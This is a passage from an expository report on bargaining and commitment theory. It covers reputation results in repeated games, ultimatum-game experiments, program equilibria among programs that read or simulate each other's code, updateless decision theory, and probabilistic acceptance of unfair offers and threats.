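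*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the example, points out a different weakness. Suppose one prisoner chooses 30 in every round whatever happens. The others then face the maximum punishment regardless of what they choose, so each of them gains by choosing 30 too, and the temperature falls to 30. In the break-even condition, the stubborn prisoner gives up 0.3 per round for a possible improvement of 69.3 over the fallback. Even permanent refusal is worthwhile if qD^k is above 0.0043.

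The reply also describes a sturdier version of the rule, which starts at a lower temperature and raises the required setting by one degree for each prisoner who departs from it. If it starts at 89, it can keep raising the temperature until at least ten prisoners depart. Another reader of the essay simulated a hundred learning agents, each choosing among four strategies, and reported that in all ten runs every agent ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps.

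The stubborn prisoner succeeds because everyone else also wants a lower temperature and needs only a reason to stop enforcing the rule. But a committer that gets 3.5 from the skewed bargain does not want it to end, so a refusal has to change what the committer expects the responder to accept.

### When both sides will be there for a long time

A responder that will play again may also refuse, playing something other than its best response, to test whether the policy is really fixed. This undermines the guarantee that Fudenberg and Levine proved for a committer facing responders that each play once.

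*Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1993) shows that the guarantee still holds in games where the policy the committer would most like to commit to holds the responder to its minimax payoff. If the responder gives any positive probability to the committer being bound to that policy, a sufficiently patient committer gets nearly its commitment payoff or more in every Nash equilibrium.

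The proof is in Schmidt's 1992 working paper of the same title. A responder that accepts gets its minimax payoff now and can secure at least that much in any later round. A responder that refuses loses something now, so it must expect more than its minimax payoff later, which it can get only if the committer departs from the policy. Because the responder discounts the future, it must assign at least a certain minimum probability to a departure within a limited number of rounds. By Fudenberg and Levine's counting argument, a committer that sticks to the policy can surprise the responder only a limited number of times, so the number of refusals is also limited.

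The limit rises with the responder's patience, so the committer must be sufficiently more patient than the responder. Schmidt gives examples where it isn't and gets less than its commitment payoff as a result. In his version of the chain-store game, each side has a policy it would like to be known for. If the store always fights, it gets 3 and the competitor gets 0. If the competitor always enters, it gets 2 and the store gets 1. Which policy prevails depends on which side is more patient and on how likely each thinks the other is to be committed to its policy.

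When acceptance leaves the responder above its minimax payoff, the guarantee can fail. In Schmidt's example, the committer would get 10 per round if the responder always played its best response, but in one equilibrium the responder departs from it every twentieth round, and the committer averages 9.5. The responder is certain that the committer will follow its policy as long as play goes as expected. But it doesn't switch to its best response in the twentieth round, because there is a 10 percent chance that the committer is of a type that would retaliate against any change in the pattern. An ordinary committer can't show that it wouldn't retaliate, because the responder would see its reaction only after changing the pattern.

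The skewed policy in the prisoner's dilemma also leaves the responder above its minimax payoff, so Schmidt's guarantee doesn't cover that policy. His theorem applies to the policy of always defecting, but always defecting gives the committer a payoff of only 2, which it could have secured anyway.

*Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) gets a much stronger result by adding noise. In its model, players see only an imperfect signal of each other's actions, so a cooperative move sometimes looks like a defection. These accidents trigger the committer's rewards and punishments, so the responder learns how the committer reacts without having to test it. If the responder is patient and the committer is much more patient still, the committer gets nearly the highest payoff that leaves the responder with its minimax payoff. The proof assumes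 that the responder gives some probability to every non-random policy with limited memory.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. With little noise, the committer gets close to 1.5 in every equilibrium. It can do so by alternating between cooperation and defection while the responder always cooperates, which leaves the responder with about 0. With the payoffs of the four-round game, the corresponding outcome is about 3.67 for the committer and 2 for the responder, an even more lopsided split than the one under the skewed policy.

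Refusing such a committer now to get better terms later is a poor strategy. Celentani and colleagues suggest that the difference in patience might arise because the committer faces many similar responders in turn, each of whom sees all earlier play but takes part in only some of the rounds. The less noise there is, the more patient the committer must be for the result to hold. With no noise, the result can fail even if the responder considers only two types of committer. In their counterexample, two equally patient players reach an equilibrium in which the committer gets 1, although its best commitment would have earned 2.

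### Why people reject offers

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, and hundreds have followed. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) surveys this work and reports that responders in industrialized societies usually reject offers below 20 percent of the sum. They do so even when they play once and anonymously, so they cannot be hoping for better offers from the same proposer. When asked why, they generally say the offers were unfair.

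Larger sums make little difference. Fehr and Henrich cite a study by Cameron in which Indonesian participants divided an amount equal to three months of their income, and another in which American students divided 100 dollars. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, a later paper on a multiplayer version of the game, describes high stakes as slightly reducing rejections, after which offers fall.

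Some researchers explain these refusals as a habit. Humans evolved in small groups where they met the same people repeatedly, so refusing a bad deal usually benefited them, and people may carry the habit into laboratory experiments where it doesn't. Fehr and Henrich reply that people readily distinguish those they will meet again from those they won't. When participants could pay to punish members who contributed too little to a common fund, they contributed 95 percent of their money if they stayed in the same group, but only 60 to 70 percent if they would not meet again.

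*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports the cleanest test of refusing an offer now to get better ones later. Participants played ten ultimatum games, each over 10 units of money, with a new partner each time. In each game, the responder stated the smallest offer they would accept. In one condition, proposers saw how the responder had behaved in earlier games, so a responder who refused low offers could hope for better ones from later proposers. In the other, proposers had no such information, so refusing could not earn the responder a reputation.

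The average threshold was about 3 units when proposers could not see the responder's record and more than 4 when they could. Of the 94 responders, 82 percent set a higher threshold when their record was visible, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant. Thresholds fell when participants moved from the visible condition to the hidden one.

So people do refuse offers to get better ones later, but this explains only part of what they refuse. The threshold of 3 without a visible record reflects anger, fairness or something similar, and the increase of a unit or more with a visible record reflects the incentive. Because people raised their thresholds when their record was visible, their refusals without one are unlikely to have come from a failure to understand when reputation matters.

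Because the fallback payoff in this game is zero, a responder who rejects an offer of 3 units loses all 3. If rejecting it raises each later offer from 3 to 4, she comes out ahead only if at least four games remain.

Fehr and Fischbacher also report an experiment in which the punisher had nothing to gain. An allocator with 100 units could give any amount to someone who had nothing. A third person, with 50 units, could spend them to reduce the allocator's income by three units for every unit spent. Of the people in this third role, 55 percent punished allocators who gave away less than half.

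### Whether rejection raises later offers

Rejecting an offer out of anger can still teach a proposer to offer more. In another experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, ten proposers met a different responder in each of ten rounds. After a rejection, they raised their next offer by 7 percent of the sum being divided. The sample is small, and proposers who had just made an unusually low offer might have returned to a higher one anyway. The increase also went to the next responder, not to the one who had given up money by rejecting.

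Proposers also respond to refusals they merely expect. In the dictator game, where the other person cannot refuse, people give much less on average than they offer in the ultimatum game.

Over a long series of games, the result depends on whether responders learn to accept low offers before proposers learn that low offers fail. Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Learning (not) to yield* with 128 students, who kept the role of proposer or responder for 100 rounds. In each round, a proposer offered part of 10 points while a responder stated the least she would take, and then each saw the other's choice. Offers averaged 4.97 points and demands 4.79, and play converged on equal shares.

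This doesn't clearly show that refusal works, because many participants needed no teaching. Of the 64 proposers, 27 offered an equal share throughout, and 21 of the 64 responders always demanded one. All of them had also played ultimatum games before. Pairs changed at random within groups of four proposers and four responders, so each proposer met each responder about 25 times on average. Toward the very end, when toughness could gain them little, players became more tolerant of unequal shares. This fits the idea that some of the earlier toughness was meant to win better terms later, but the change was brief.

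When the same two people play each other repeatedly, each has more to gain from appearing tough. *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining* (Slembeck, 1999) found that fixed pairs behaved more competitively and failed to agree more often than players who changed partners, and that a significant number of participants were "tough" players. A proposer who makes low offers and a responder who rejects them may each be waiting for the other to yield. Both lose in every round this continues, and both may never recover what they lost.

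A responder could avoid this contest by binding herself before the proposer makes an offer. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave responders that power, which in theory reverses the two roles. The responders used it, but demanded less than theory predicts and less than proposers keep for themselves in the ordinary game.

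## Refusing by a rule fixed in advance

A responder that binds itself before any offer arrives chooses a response rule, which specifies its reply to each policy it might face. One such rule is to always play the best response. Another is to cooperate with committers that cooperate in every round and defect against the rest. Some theorists hold that a responder should compare rules rather than individual replies, because a committer that can read the rule will take it into account when choosing a policy. If they are right, refusing can make sense even in a single encounter, where the responder has no later chance to make up for the loss.

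### How a rule reverses the roles

Suppose the committer in the four-round prisoner's dilemma can choose either the skewed policy or a policy of cooperating in all four rounds with any responder that does the same. The committer reads the responder's rule before choosing. Payoffs are per round.

| Responder's rule | Committer's payoff from the skewed policy | Committer's payoff from full cooperation | Committer's choice | Responder's payoff |
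|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either policy | 3.5 | 3 | Skewed policy | 2.25 |
| Refuse the skewed policy | 2 | 3 | Full cooperation | 3 |

The two rules differ only in how they treat the skewed policy. Under the second rule, the responder in effect moves first, and the committer plays the best response.

Refusing the skewed policy would lose the responder 0.25 per round, but a committer that has read the rule gains nothing by offering that policy, so the responder loses nothing. The restaurant customer had to miss dinners before the owner lowered his prices, but she might not have missed any if he had known beforehand that she would walk out.

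This reversal does not inherently favour fair outcomes. The responder could adopt a greedier rule and accept only a committer that cooperates in all four rounds while the responder defects in one. The committer would comply, because it would get 2.25 by doing so and 2 otherwise, and the responder would get 3.5.

Something must hold the responder to its rule. If it only intends to refuse, it is still open to Selten's objection that it will prefer 2.25 to 2 once the offer is made.

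### Threats and promises

Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. In one of his games, Column moves first and picks I or II, and Row answers with i or ii. If Column picks I, Row gets 1 from i and 0 from ii, so Row answers i and Column gets 2. Suppose Row commits in advance to answering I with ii and II with i. Column then gets 0 from I and 1 from II, so it picks II, which is what Row wanted. Schelling adds that how badly carrying out the threat would hurt Row doesn't matter, as long as Column believes the threat and is rational.

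Row can make its threat to refuse believable as the house buyer did, with a forfeit larger than what it would gain by giving in. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, any forfeit over 1 point is enough to commit the responder to refusing the skewed policy. If the committer defected in only one round out of eight, the forfeit would have to exceed 2.5 points for every four rounds. The greediest offers therefore require the smallest forfeit, because the responder loses least by refusing them, though that small loss doesn't make a threat believable without a forfeit.

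Penalties of the right size are not always available. In another of Schelling's games, one player's threat needs a penalty of at least 3 and the other's needs at least 4. If the only penalty either can arrange is at least 3 but less than 4, only the first player can threaten.

A response rule usually needs a promise as well as a threat. In a game Schelling gives, Column would get 5 by picking I if Row made no commitment. Row threatens to answer I with a move that leaves Column with 1. The threat fails on its own because, if Column picked II instead, Row would prefer the answer that leaves Column with 0. Row must also promise to give the other answer to II, which leaves Column with 4. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if the committer's fair policy is to cooperate whatever happens. The responder would do better to defect against that policy, so the committer has no reason to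 adopt it unless the responder's rule also promises cooperation in return.

Schelling advises choosing a rule that leaves as little room for judgment as possible. A rule of refusing "unfair" policies is weak, because once a skewed offer has arrived, both sides would gain by agreeing to call it fair. A rule that counts rounds of cooperation leaves less to argue about, even if the exact number is arbitrary. Obstinacy can deter a threat that nobody has yet made, but Schelling notes that avoiding the message does no good once the other side has committed to the threat.

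### Programs that read each other

A computer program can hold an agent to a rule without any penalty, because it runs as its author wrote it. In a program game, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. One such program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is:

```
if the opponent's program is identical to this one:
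    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a program that behaves differently, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium of the program game, called a program equilibrium. In an ordinary single round, mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium.

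Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call programs of this kind CliqueBots in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). In a podcast interview with Filan, *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that the idea dates from 1984 and that several people later reinvented it. He also suggests that human institutions already resemble programs to some extent. For example, a government that announces that it does not negotiate with terrorists has made part of its decision rule public.

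Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, proved a folk theorem for these games. Players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each gets at least its minimax payoff. The proof extends the short program above. Each program checks whether the other is the agreed one, then plays its part in the agreed outcome if it is and punishes the other player if it isn't.

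The agreed outcome can be very uneven. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld describes to Filan, each player either takes 1 for itself or gives the other player 3 (cooperates). In one program equilibrium, the first player cooperates 60 percent of the time and the second always cooperates, so the first gets 3.4 on average and the second gets 1.8. The second player accepts this because any other program would leave it with at most 1.

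The skewed bargain is also a program equilibrium. One program cooperates 75 percent of the time and its partner always cooperates, for average payoffs of 3.5 and 2.25, and both defect against any other program. A program that insists on skewed offers can therefore be part of an equilibrium, just as one that refuses them can. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that refusal by rule can be stable, but it gives no reason to expect the fair rule.

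### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional commitments are common outside computing. A shop may advertise an item for 500 dollars and promise to match any competitor's price. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai et al., 2007) cites earlier work showing that if all sellers make this promise, charging the monopoly price becomes the best choice for each of them. A seller considering a price cut knows beforehand that it will win no customers. These response rules benefit the sellers at the expense of buyers, who have no part in the arrangement.

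Rules that refer to each other can also fail to determine an outcome. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by 50 dollars, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each commit to matching the other could both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't determine which. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments.

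Kalai and colleagues avoid such cases by building their model on a well-defined set of commitment devices. They prove that for any finite two-player game, even when it is played only once, there is a commitment game whose equilibria produce every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. The commitments are voluntary, because either player may play the original game without one.

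Their result, published in a journal in 2010, covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because the players can randomize jointly. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places, and each prefers a different one. They get 2 and 1 at the first place, 1 and 2 at the second, and nothing if they miss each other. If each tosses a coin separately, they meet only half the time and average 0.75 each. If they share one coin toss, they always meet and average 1.5 each. They can do this without a trusted third person if each secretly calls heads or tails, and they go to the first place if the calls match and the second if they differ. If either player calls at random, the odds are even whatever the other calls.

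Under this theorem, the committer in the prisoner's dilemma could get anything from 2 to about 3.67, so the theorem does not single out the fair bargain any more than Tennenholtz's does. Kalai and colleagues say they aim only to map out what is mathematically possible, and that their devices would need further development before practical use.

### Making a rule less brittle

If two authors each write the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and one of them types an extra space, the programs defect against each other. The same happens if one author writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", although the logic is identical. The authors must agree on the text in advance, which is hardest for strangers who write their programs separately, who would also find such a rule most useful.

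A program that checks its opponent's code for something looser than an exact copy is easier to deceive. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, in about 2014, in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

Much of the later research has tried to make programs respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. In one approach, a program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, each seems to need the other's answer first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other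 cooperates, so both would cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that the method still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided that the limit is high enough.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected on finding one, the same reasoning would lead both to defect.

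Another approach is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2019) solves this by having each program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulate its opponent. The chain of simulations then ends with probability 1, after about 19 simulations on average if ε is 5 percent. With this report's payoffs, a program that always defects against such an opponent gets 2.15 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. Oesterheld is fairly sure that a simulating program and a proof-based one would also cooperate with each other.

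Programs of this simple kind, which simulate their opponents, cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Each gets only one simulated action from its opponent, so it cannot follow a rule that depends on a longer history. With three players, each simulation would have to start nearly two more on average, so new simulations would start faster than old ones ended. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Every simulation then stops at the same number in the sequence, and the programs can reach every outcome in the theorem.

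Programs that simulate each other can fail to coordinate punishment if they don't share random numbers. Suppose Alice's program occasionally defects at random, and punishing her requires both of the other players. Their programs simulate hers with different random numbers, so one simulation may show her defecting while the other shows her cooperating, and the two players then fail to punish her together.

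Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, let the agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with perhaps a 1 percent chance at each level that no further simulation runs. An agent cannot tell whether it is real. If it defects, it is probably in a simulation, where defecting only makes the agents watching it less cooperative. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The case for refusing now to get better terms later therefore applies even to a single encounter, with simulated rounds in place of earlier ones.

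The equivalence also carries over the unfair equilibria of repeated games. For example, an agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other agent accepts being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

Program equilibrium research still has no formal definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that the term describes an intuition, shared by many researchers, that a harmless difference between two programs should not destroy cooperation. Researchers have no general answer to how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5 percent more often than it should.

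### Updateless decision theory

A program follows its rule automatically, but an agent that can reconsider when the offer arrives needs a reason to keep to the rule. Updateless decision theory is an attempt to provide one. The Arbital entry *Updateless decision theories* credits the theory to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. An ordinary decision-maker updates its beliefs on what it observes, then picks the best action. An updateless one picks the policy that was best by its original beliefs, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it observes. According to the entry, such an agent refuses bad bargains in the ultimatum game and resists simple forms of blackmail.

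In the standard illustration, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, he pays you 1,000 dollars, but only if he predicts that you would have paid had it landed heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 450 dollars on average. An updateless agent pays even after the coin lands heads, when paying only loses 100 dollars.

Refusing a skewed policy has the same structure. The responder gives up 0.25 per round when it is offered one, because being disposed to refuse earns it 3 when the committer foresees the refusal and offers full cooperation.

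Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected consequences given what the agent now knows. It gives the opposite advice, to accept, for the same reason as Selten, which is that refusing after the committer has chosen only makes the agent worse off. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would have been worth signing a contract beforehand to refuse, and still deny that someone who never signed one should act as if they had.

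A stronger version of the causal argument is that the responder ends up refusing only those committers on which refusal is wasted. A committer that reads the rule and responds to it never offers the skewed policy, so a responder that receives the offer learns that the committer either could not read the rule or ignored it.

Yudkowsky gives the updateless answer in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He denies that rational choice ever meant choosing the best action within the situation one happens to be in. The wasted refusals are part of a policy that does better overall. Suppose 40 percent of committers adjust to the responder's rule after reading it, and the rest offer everyone the skewed policy. A responder whose rule is to refuse the skewed policy gets 3 from the first group and 2 from the second, for an average of 2.4. A responder that accepts it gets 2.25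 from both groups.

The committers in this example respond only to what the responder would do if it received the skewed policy, however it reasons. One could object that they simply reward agents for holding one theory of choice over another, but that complaint fits a different case, described by Filan, in which someone works out which decision theory you use, punches you if it is the wrong one, and otherwise gives you a million dollars. Arbital's entry counts a problem as fair to updateless agents when payoffs depend on what they would do given any observation, including ones they never make. A large part of the dispute is whether a theory of choice has to do well on such problems.

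Another part of the disagreement may be verbal. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes calling theories of this family "commitment theory" and no longer treating them as rivals to causal decision theory. This fits program games well, because a programmer who follows causal decision theory would write a program that refuses, since writing it affects what others offer. The two theories differ only for an agent that is still free to reconsider. For such an agent, the updateless argument works only if committers can predict the agent's reasoning.

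### Which rule is best depends on whom one expects to meet

Refusing did better in the example because 40 percent of committers adjusted to the rule. If only 20 percent adjusted, a responder that refuses would average 2.2 and would do better to accept. Refusing and accepting do equally well at 25 percent. For the milder policy that defects in one round out of eight, refusing is worthwhile only if more than 62.5 percent of committers would respond by offering full cooperation.

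Soto's general objection is that no rule is best under every set of beliefs, so an updateless agent has to rely on its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned anything about the encounter. If that prior was badly wrong about other agents, the agent will keep to a bad rule even after seeing evidence against it. Soto considers this a serious risk in complicated environments, where an early prior is likely to have left out something important.

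Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can respond to each new fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn, but says it is hard to decide beforehand which of its actions should depend on what it learns. The more they depend on the other agent's behaviour, the better the agent can adapt to an opponent that won't change its policy, but the more an opponent can gain by refusing to change. This incentive can also drive two such agents into a race to commit first.

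One reader of the essay suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that a sharp line separates the two kinds of information. He also doubts that other agents would give up the chance to exploit an opponent that updates on its calculations.

Agents with different priors may adopt incompatible rules. Soto compares this to a disagreement about fairness, and even a small disagreement can leave both agents worse off. Suppose the responder's rule is to refuse anything below 3 per round, and the committer sincerely believes that a fair split is 2.9 for the responder and about 3.07 for itself. If neither agent changes its rule, both get 2.

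## Refusing in part: accepting some unfair offers without rewarding them

Two agents that disagree over whether 2.9 or 3 per round is fair can do better than 2 each. Suppose the responder accepts the committer's offer 93 percent of the time and defects in every round the rest of the time. The committer then expects just under 3, no more than it would get from the bargain the responder considers fair. The responder expects about 2.84. Refusing in part therefore saves most of the value of an unfair offer without making the offer worth proposing.

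### How often to accept

Suppose the responder in a 10-dollar ultimatum game considers an even split fair, and the proposer offers her 4 dollars. If she accepts with probability p, he expects 6p dollars, which is less than the 5 he would get from a fair split as long as p is below 5/6. *Ultimatum Game*, an entry on the website Arbital that Yudkowsky last updated in 2016, uses an acceptance probability of 83 percent, so the proposer expects 4.98 dollars and the responder 3.32.

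In general, let F be the committer's payoff from the fair bargain, X its payoff if the responder accepts the actual offer, and B its fallback payoff. The committer expects pX + (1 − p)B, which is less than F when

p < (F − B)/(X − B).

For the skewed policy in the prisoner's dilemma, F is 3, X is 3.5 and B is 2, so p must be below 2/3. The table gives the limit for several offers. At the limit, the committer expects exactly its fair payoff, so the responder should accept slightly less often than that.

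| Offer | Committer, if accepted | Responder, if it accepts | Limit on p | Responder's expected payoff at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars of 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| 3 dollars of 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.71 | 2.14 |
| 1 dollar of 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Committer defects one round in eight | 3.25 | 2.625 | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| Committer defects one round in four | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 2.17 |

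In the earlier example where 40 percent of committers adjust to the responder's rule, a responder that accepts the skewed policy just under two thirds of the time averages about 2.5, compared with 2.4 for one that always refuses it. Partial refusal does better than always accepting if more than 10 percent of committers adjust, while full refusal requires more than 25 percent.

The probabilistic rule improves on a fixed threshold only with proposers who would have offered less than 5 dollars anyway, through stubbornness or an honest difference of opinion. A proposer who can do the arithmetic will offer 5 dollars under either rule, as one reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about trying the rule at work, pointed out. That reader doubted that the rule was an improvement, and added that an optimistic proposer may offer less and hope for a lucky roll.

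Another reader asked why the responder shouldn't be greedier and accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. The proposer's best offer would then be two thirds of the money, but the responder would refuse it five times in nine and average only 2.96 dollars. She could have had 5 dollars under the original rule, which works well because she accepts a fair offer every time.

### How far below the limit to go

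If the responder accepts the skewed policy 66 percent of the time, the committer loses only 0.01 per round by proposing it, and a small mistake about the odds could outweigh that loss. If she accepts it 50 percent of the time, the committer loses 0.25. Lowering her acceptance rate from 66 to 50 percent costs her only 0.04 when the skewed offer arrives, because accepting it is worth little more than the fallback. The same reduction would cost her 0.64 against an offer of 4 dollars, so she has more reason to stay near the limit with that offer.

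The limit also assumes that everyone the committer might meet follows the rule. *Ultimatum Game* considers a population with some "doves", who accept most low offers. If ordinary responders accept an offer of $3 70 percent of the time, the proposer expects to make $4.90 from each. If doves accept it 90 percent of the time, he expects to make $6.30 from each dove. If he can't tell which responders are doves, he does better to offer $3 than $5 when more than 1 in 14 are.

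The other responders must refuse more often to make up for the doves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average acceptance rate across responders has to stay below two thirds. If a quarter of them always accept the skewed policy, the rest can accept it only about 56 percent of the time. If more than two thirds always accept, the rest can't deter a committer that treats everyone alike, even by always refusing.

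Laboratory responders refuse very low offers more often than the rule requires. In one set of results in *Ultimatum Game*, they accept an offer of 4 dollars 79 percent of the time, close to the rule's 83 percent, but accept 3 dollars only 45 percent of the time and 1 dollar only 20 percent. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 percent, where the rule would require rejecting about 29 percent of them. The entry suggests that this harshness may make sense in a world with doves, but anger at low offers would produce much the same pattern. People also accept 2 dollars far more often when the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. This fits both explanations, because a proposer with no choice has neither insulted the responder nor tried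 to gain at her expense.

### Bargains that get worse for both sides

A responder can also penalize an unfair demand without refusing at random. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky gives payoffs over all four rounds, with the responder's first. The responder considers (12, 12) fair and would refuse (9, 14), leaving each player with 8. The committer, however, might sincerely believe that (11, 13) is fair. That pair is only illustrative, since the payoff table allows the committer at most about 12.67 when the responder gets 11.

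If the responder accepted (11, 13), committers would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But the responder can safely accept (10, 11), because the committer gets 11 when it could have had 12, and so loses by insisting on its own standard. The committer can safely accept it too, because the responder gets 10 when it could have had 11. Both get more than 8. No fixed pattern of four rounds produces this result, but the players could get the same average payoffs over twenty rounds by both cooperating in 12, both defecting in 7, and letting the committer defect alone in 1.

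Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. Each agent lists bargains, starting with the one it considers fair and getting worse for both sides at every step. With the agent's own payoff first, the list might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), and stop well short of the fallback. The other agent makes a list from its own starting point, and the two should be able to meet unless one of them has a very distorted idea of fairness. An agent that starts from a greedier idea of fairness pushes the meeting point down and gets less.

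The lists don't specify how quickly the other side's payoff should fall. One reader worked out that if both agents follow the principle, each does best to make the other's losses as small as possible. In the limit, each agent gets almost exactly what the other believes it deserves.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who commented on the post, proposed going straight to that result. Each side names a bargain it considers fair, then gets the payoff the other side named for it. In the example, the responder gets 11 and the committer gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11).

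The difficulty is that neither side's payoff depends on the figure it names for the other. The committer gets 12 whether it names 11 for the responder or only 8. Other readers objected that even a slightly spiteful agent would name the lowest figure it could, and that any agent could threaten to do so without lowering its own payoff. Armstrong agreed that blackmail was possible but thought every scheme was vulnerable to it. Still, a small penalty for unfair claims would give an indifferent agent a reason not to make them.

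Yudkowsky had another reason to keep the penalty, which anticipates the argument about doves. If a few agents accept unfair bargains, and greedy claims lose nothing against everyone else, each agent gains by adopting a greedier standard. But when two agents with greedy standards meet, they destroy a great deal of value. So the penalty must be large enough to outweigh what a greedy agent gains from the few who give in.

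### From offers to threats

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends random acceptance from offers to threats and ultimatums. The responder compares what the other side would get from a fair settlement with what it would get if the responder gave in. The responder then gives in just rarely enough that the other side does no better on average by threatening than by settling fairly.

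Samin's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other then swerves 97 percent of the time, the committed driver expects 1.85, less than he would have expected from the coin toss. The other driver expects about −4, much better than the −100 he would get by never swerving.

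The choice of F matters when applying the formula to threats. In the prisoner's dilemma with the destructive third move, the committer demands 4.5 per round and threatens to reduce both payoffs to 0. If F is 3, the payoff from full cooperation, the responder can give in almost two thirds of the time and still leave the committer worse off than under full cooperation. But if the committer would otherwise have received 2 from mutual defection, it still gains almost 1 per round by making the threat. To remove that gain, the responder must give in less than 44 percent of the time.

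Yudkowsky's 2013 definition of an unexploitable agent is stricter. If bargaining fails, such an agent should do worse than it would have without a bargain only if its opponent also does worse. Judged by average payoffs, giving in 44 percent of the time meets this definition, but giving in 67 percent of the time doesn't. Yudkowsky takes the definition to rule out ever giving in to blackmail.

### What the responder has to know

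The formula uses only the committer's payoffs, so a responder that doesn't know them can't calculate how often to accept. Samin advises such a responder not to give in to threats at all. This advice is awkward when the apparent threat comes from something with no payoffs, such as a falling rock.

The responder also has to see what the committer is claiming. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022), a responder sees the other side's claim only imperfectly and then accepts or contests it. The two sometimes fight even though each knows exactly what the other wants, and noisier observation makes fighting more likely. In a repeated game, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the other side also sees the signal the responder reacts to, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it.

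Even when the committer's claim is clear, his fallback payoff, what he gets if the responder refuses, may not be clear. Readers of Samin's post pointed out that a committer can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose the proposer first demands 9 dollars of 10 and the responder accepts half the time. If he follows every refusal with an even split, he averages 7 dollars and she averages 3. The rule fails here because the proposer's fallback is now the 5 dollars he will get from the second offer instead of 0, so the formula puts the limit on p for the first offer at zero.

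Samin's solution is to turn down every opening offer, explain the rule, and leave acceptance to chance only for a final offer. The reader who raised the problem was not satisfied. Someone may return with a better offer because an alternative fell through or because new information changed the goods' value. Refusing to reopen talks would lose good bargains, but a responder often can't tell an honest second offer from one planned from the start.

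The committer has to believe that the responder will roll the dice and abide by the result. Once the offer arrives, the responder still does best by accepting, so it has a reason to ignore a roll that means rejecting, or to roll again. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a case where the roll was private. Before a performance review, its author gave his boss a schedule of the chances that he would stay: 100 percent with the top rating, 90 percent with an average one, 70 percent with a below-average one, and 50 percent if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

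The author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial firm, didn't let his boss see the roll because he didn't want to reveal that he was leaving before he had found another job. He offered to fix the random number in advance and hand over a coded fingerprint of it, so that his boss could check later that he hadn't changed it, but the company thought this unnecessary. One reader warned that in most workplaces the schedule would look like a nasty trick and permanently damage trust.

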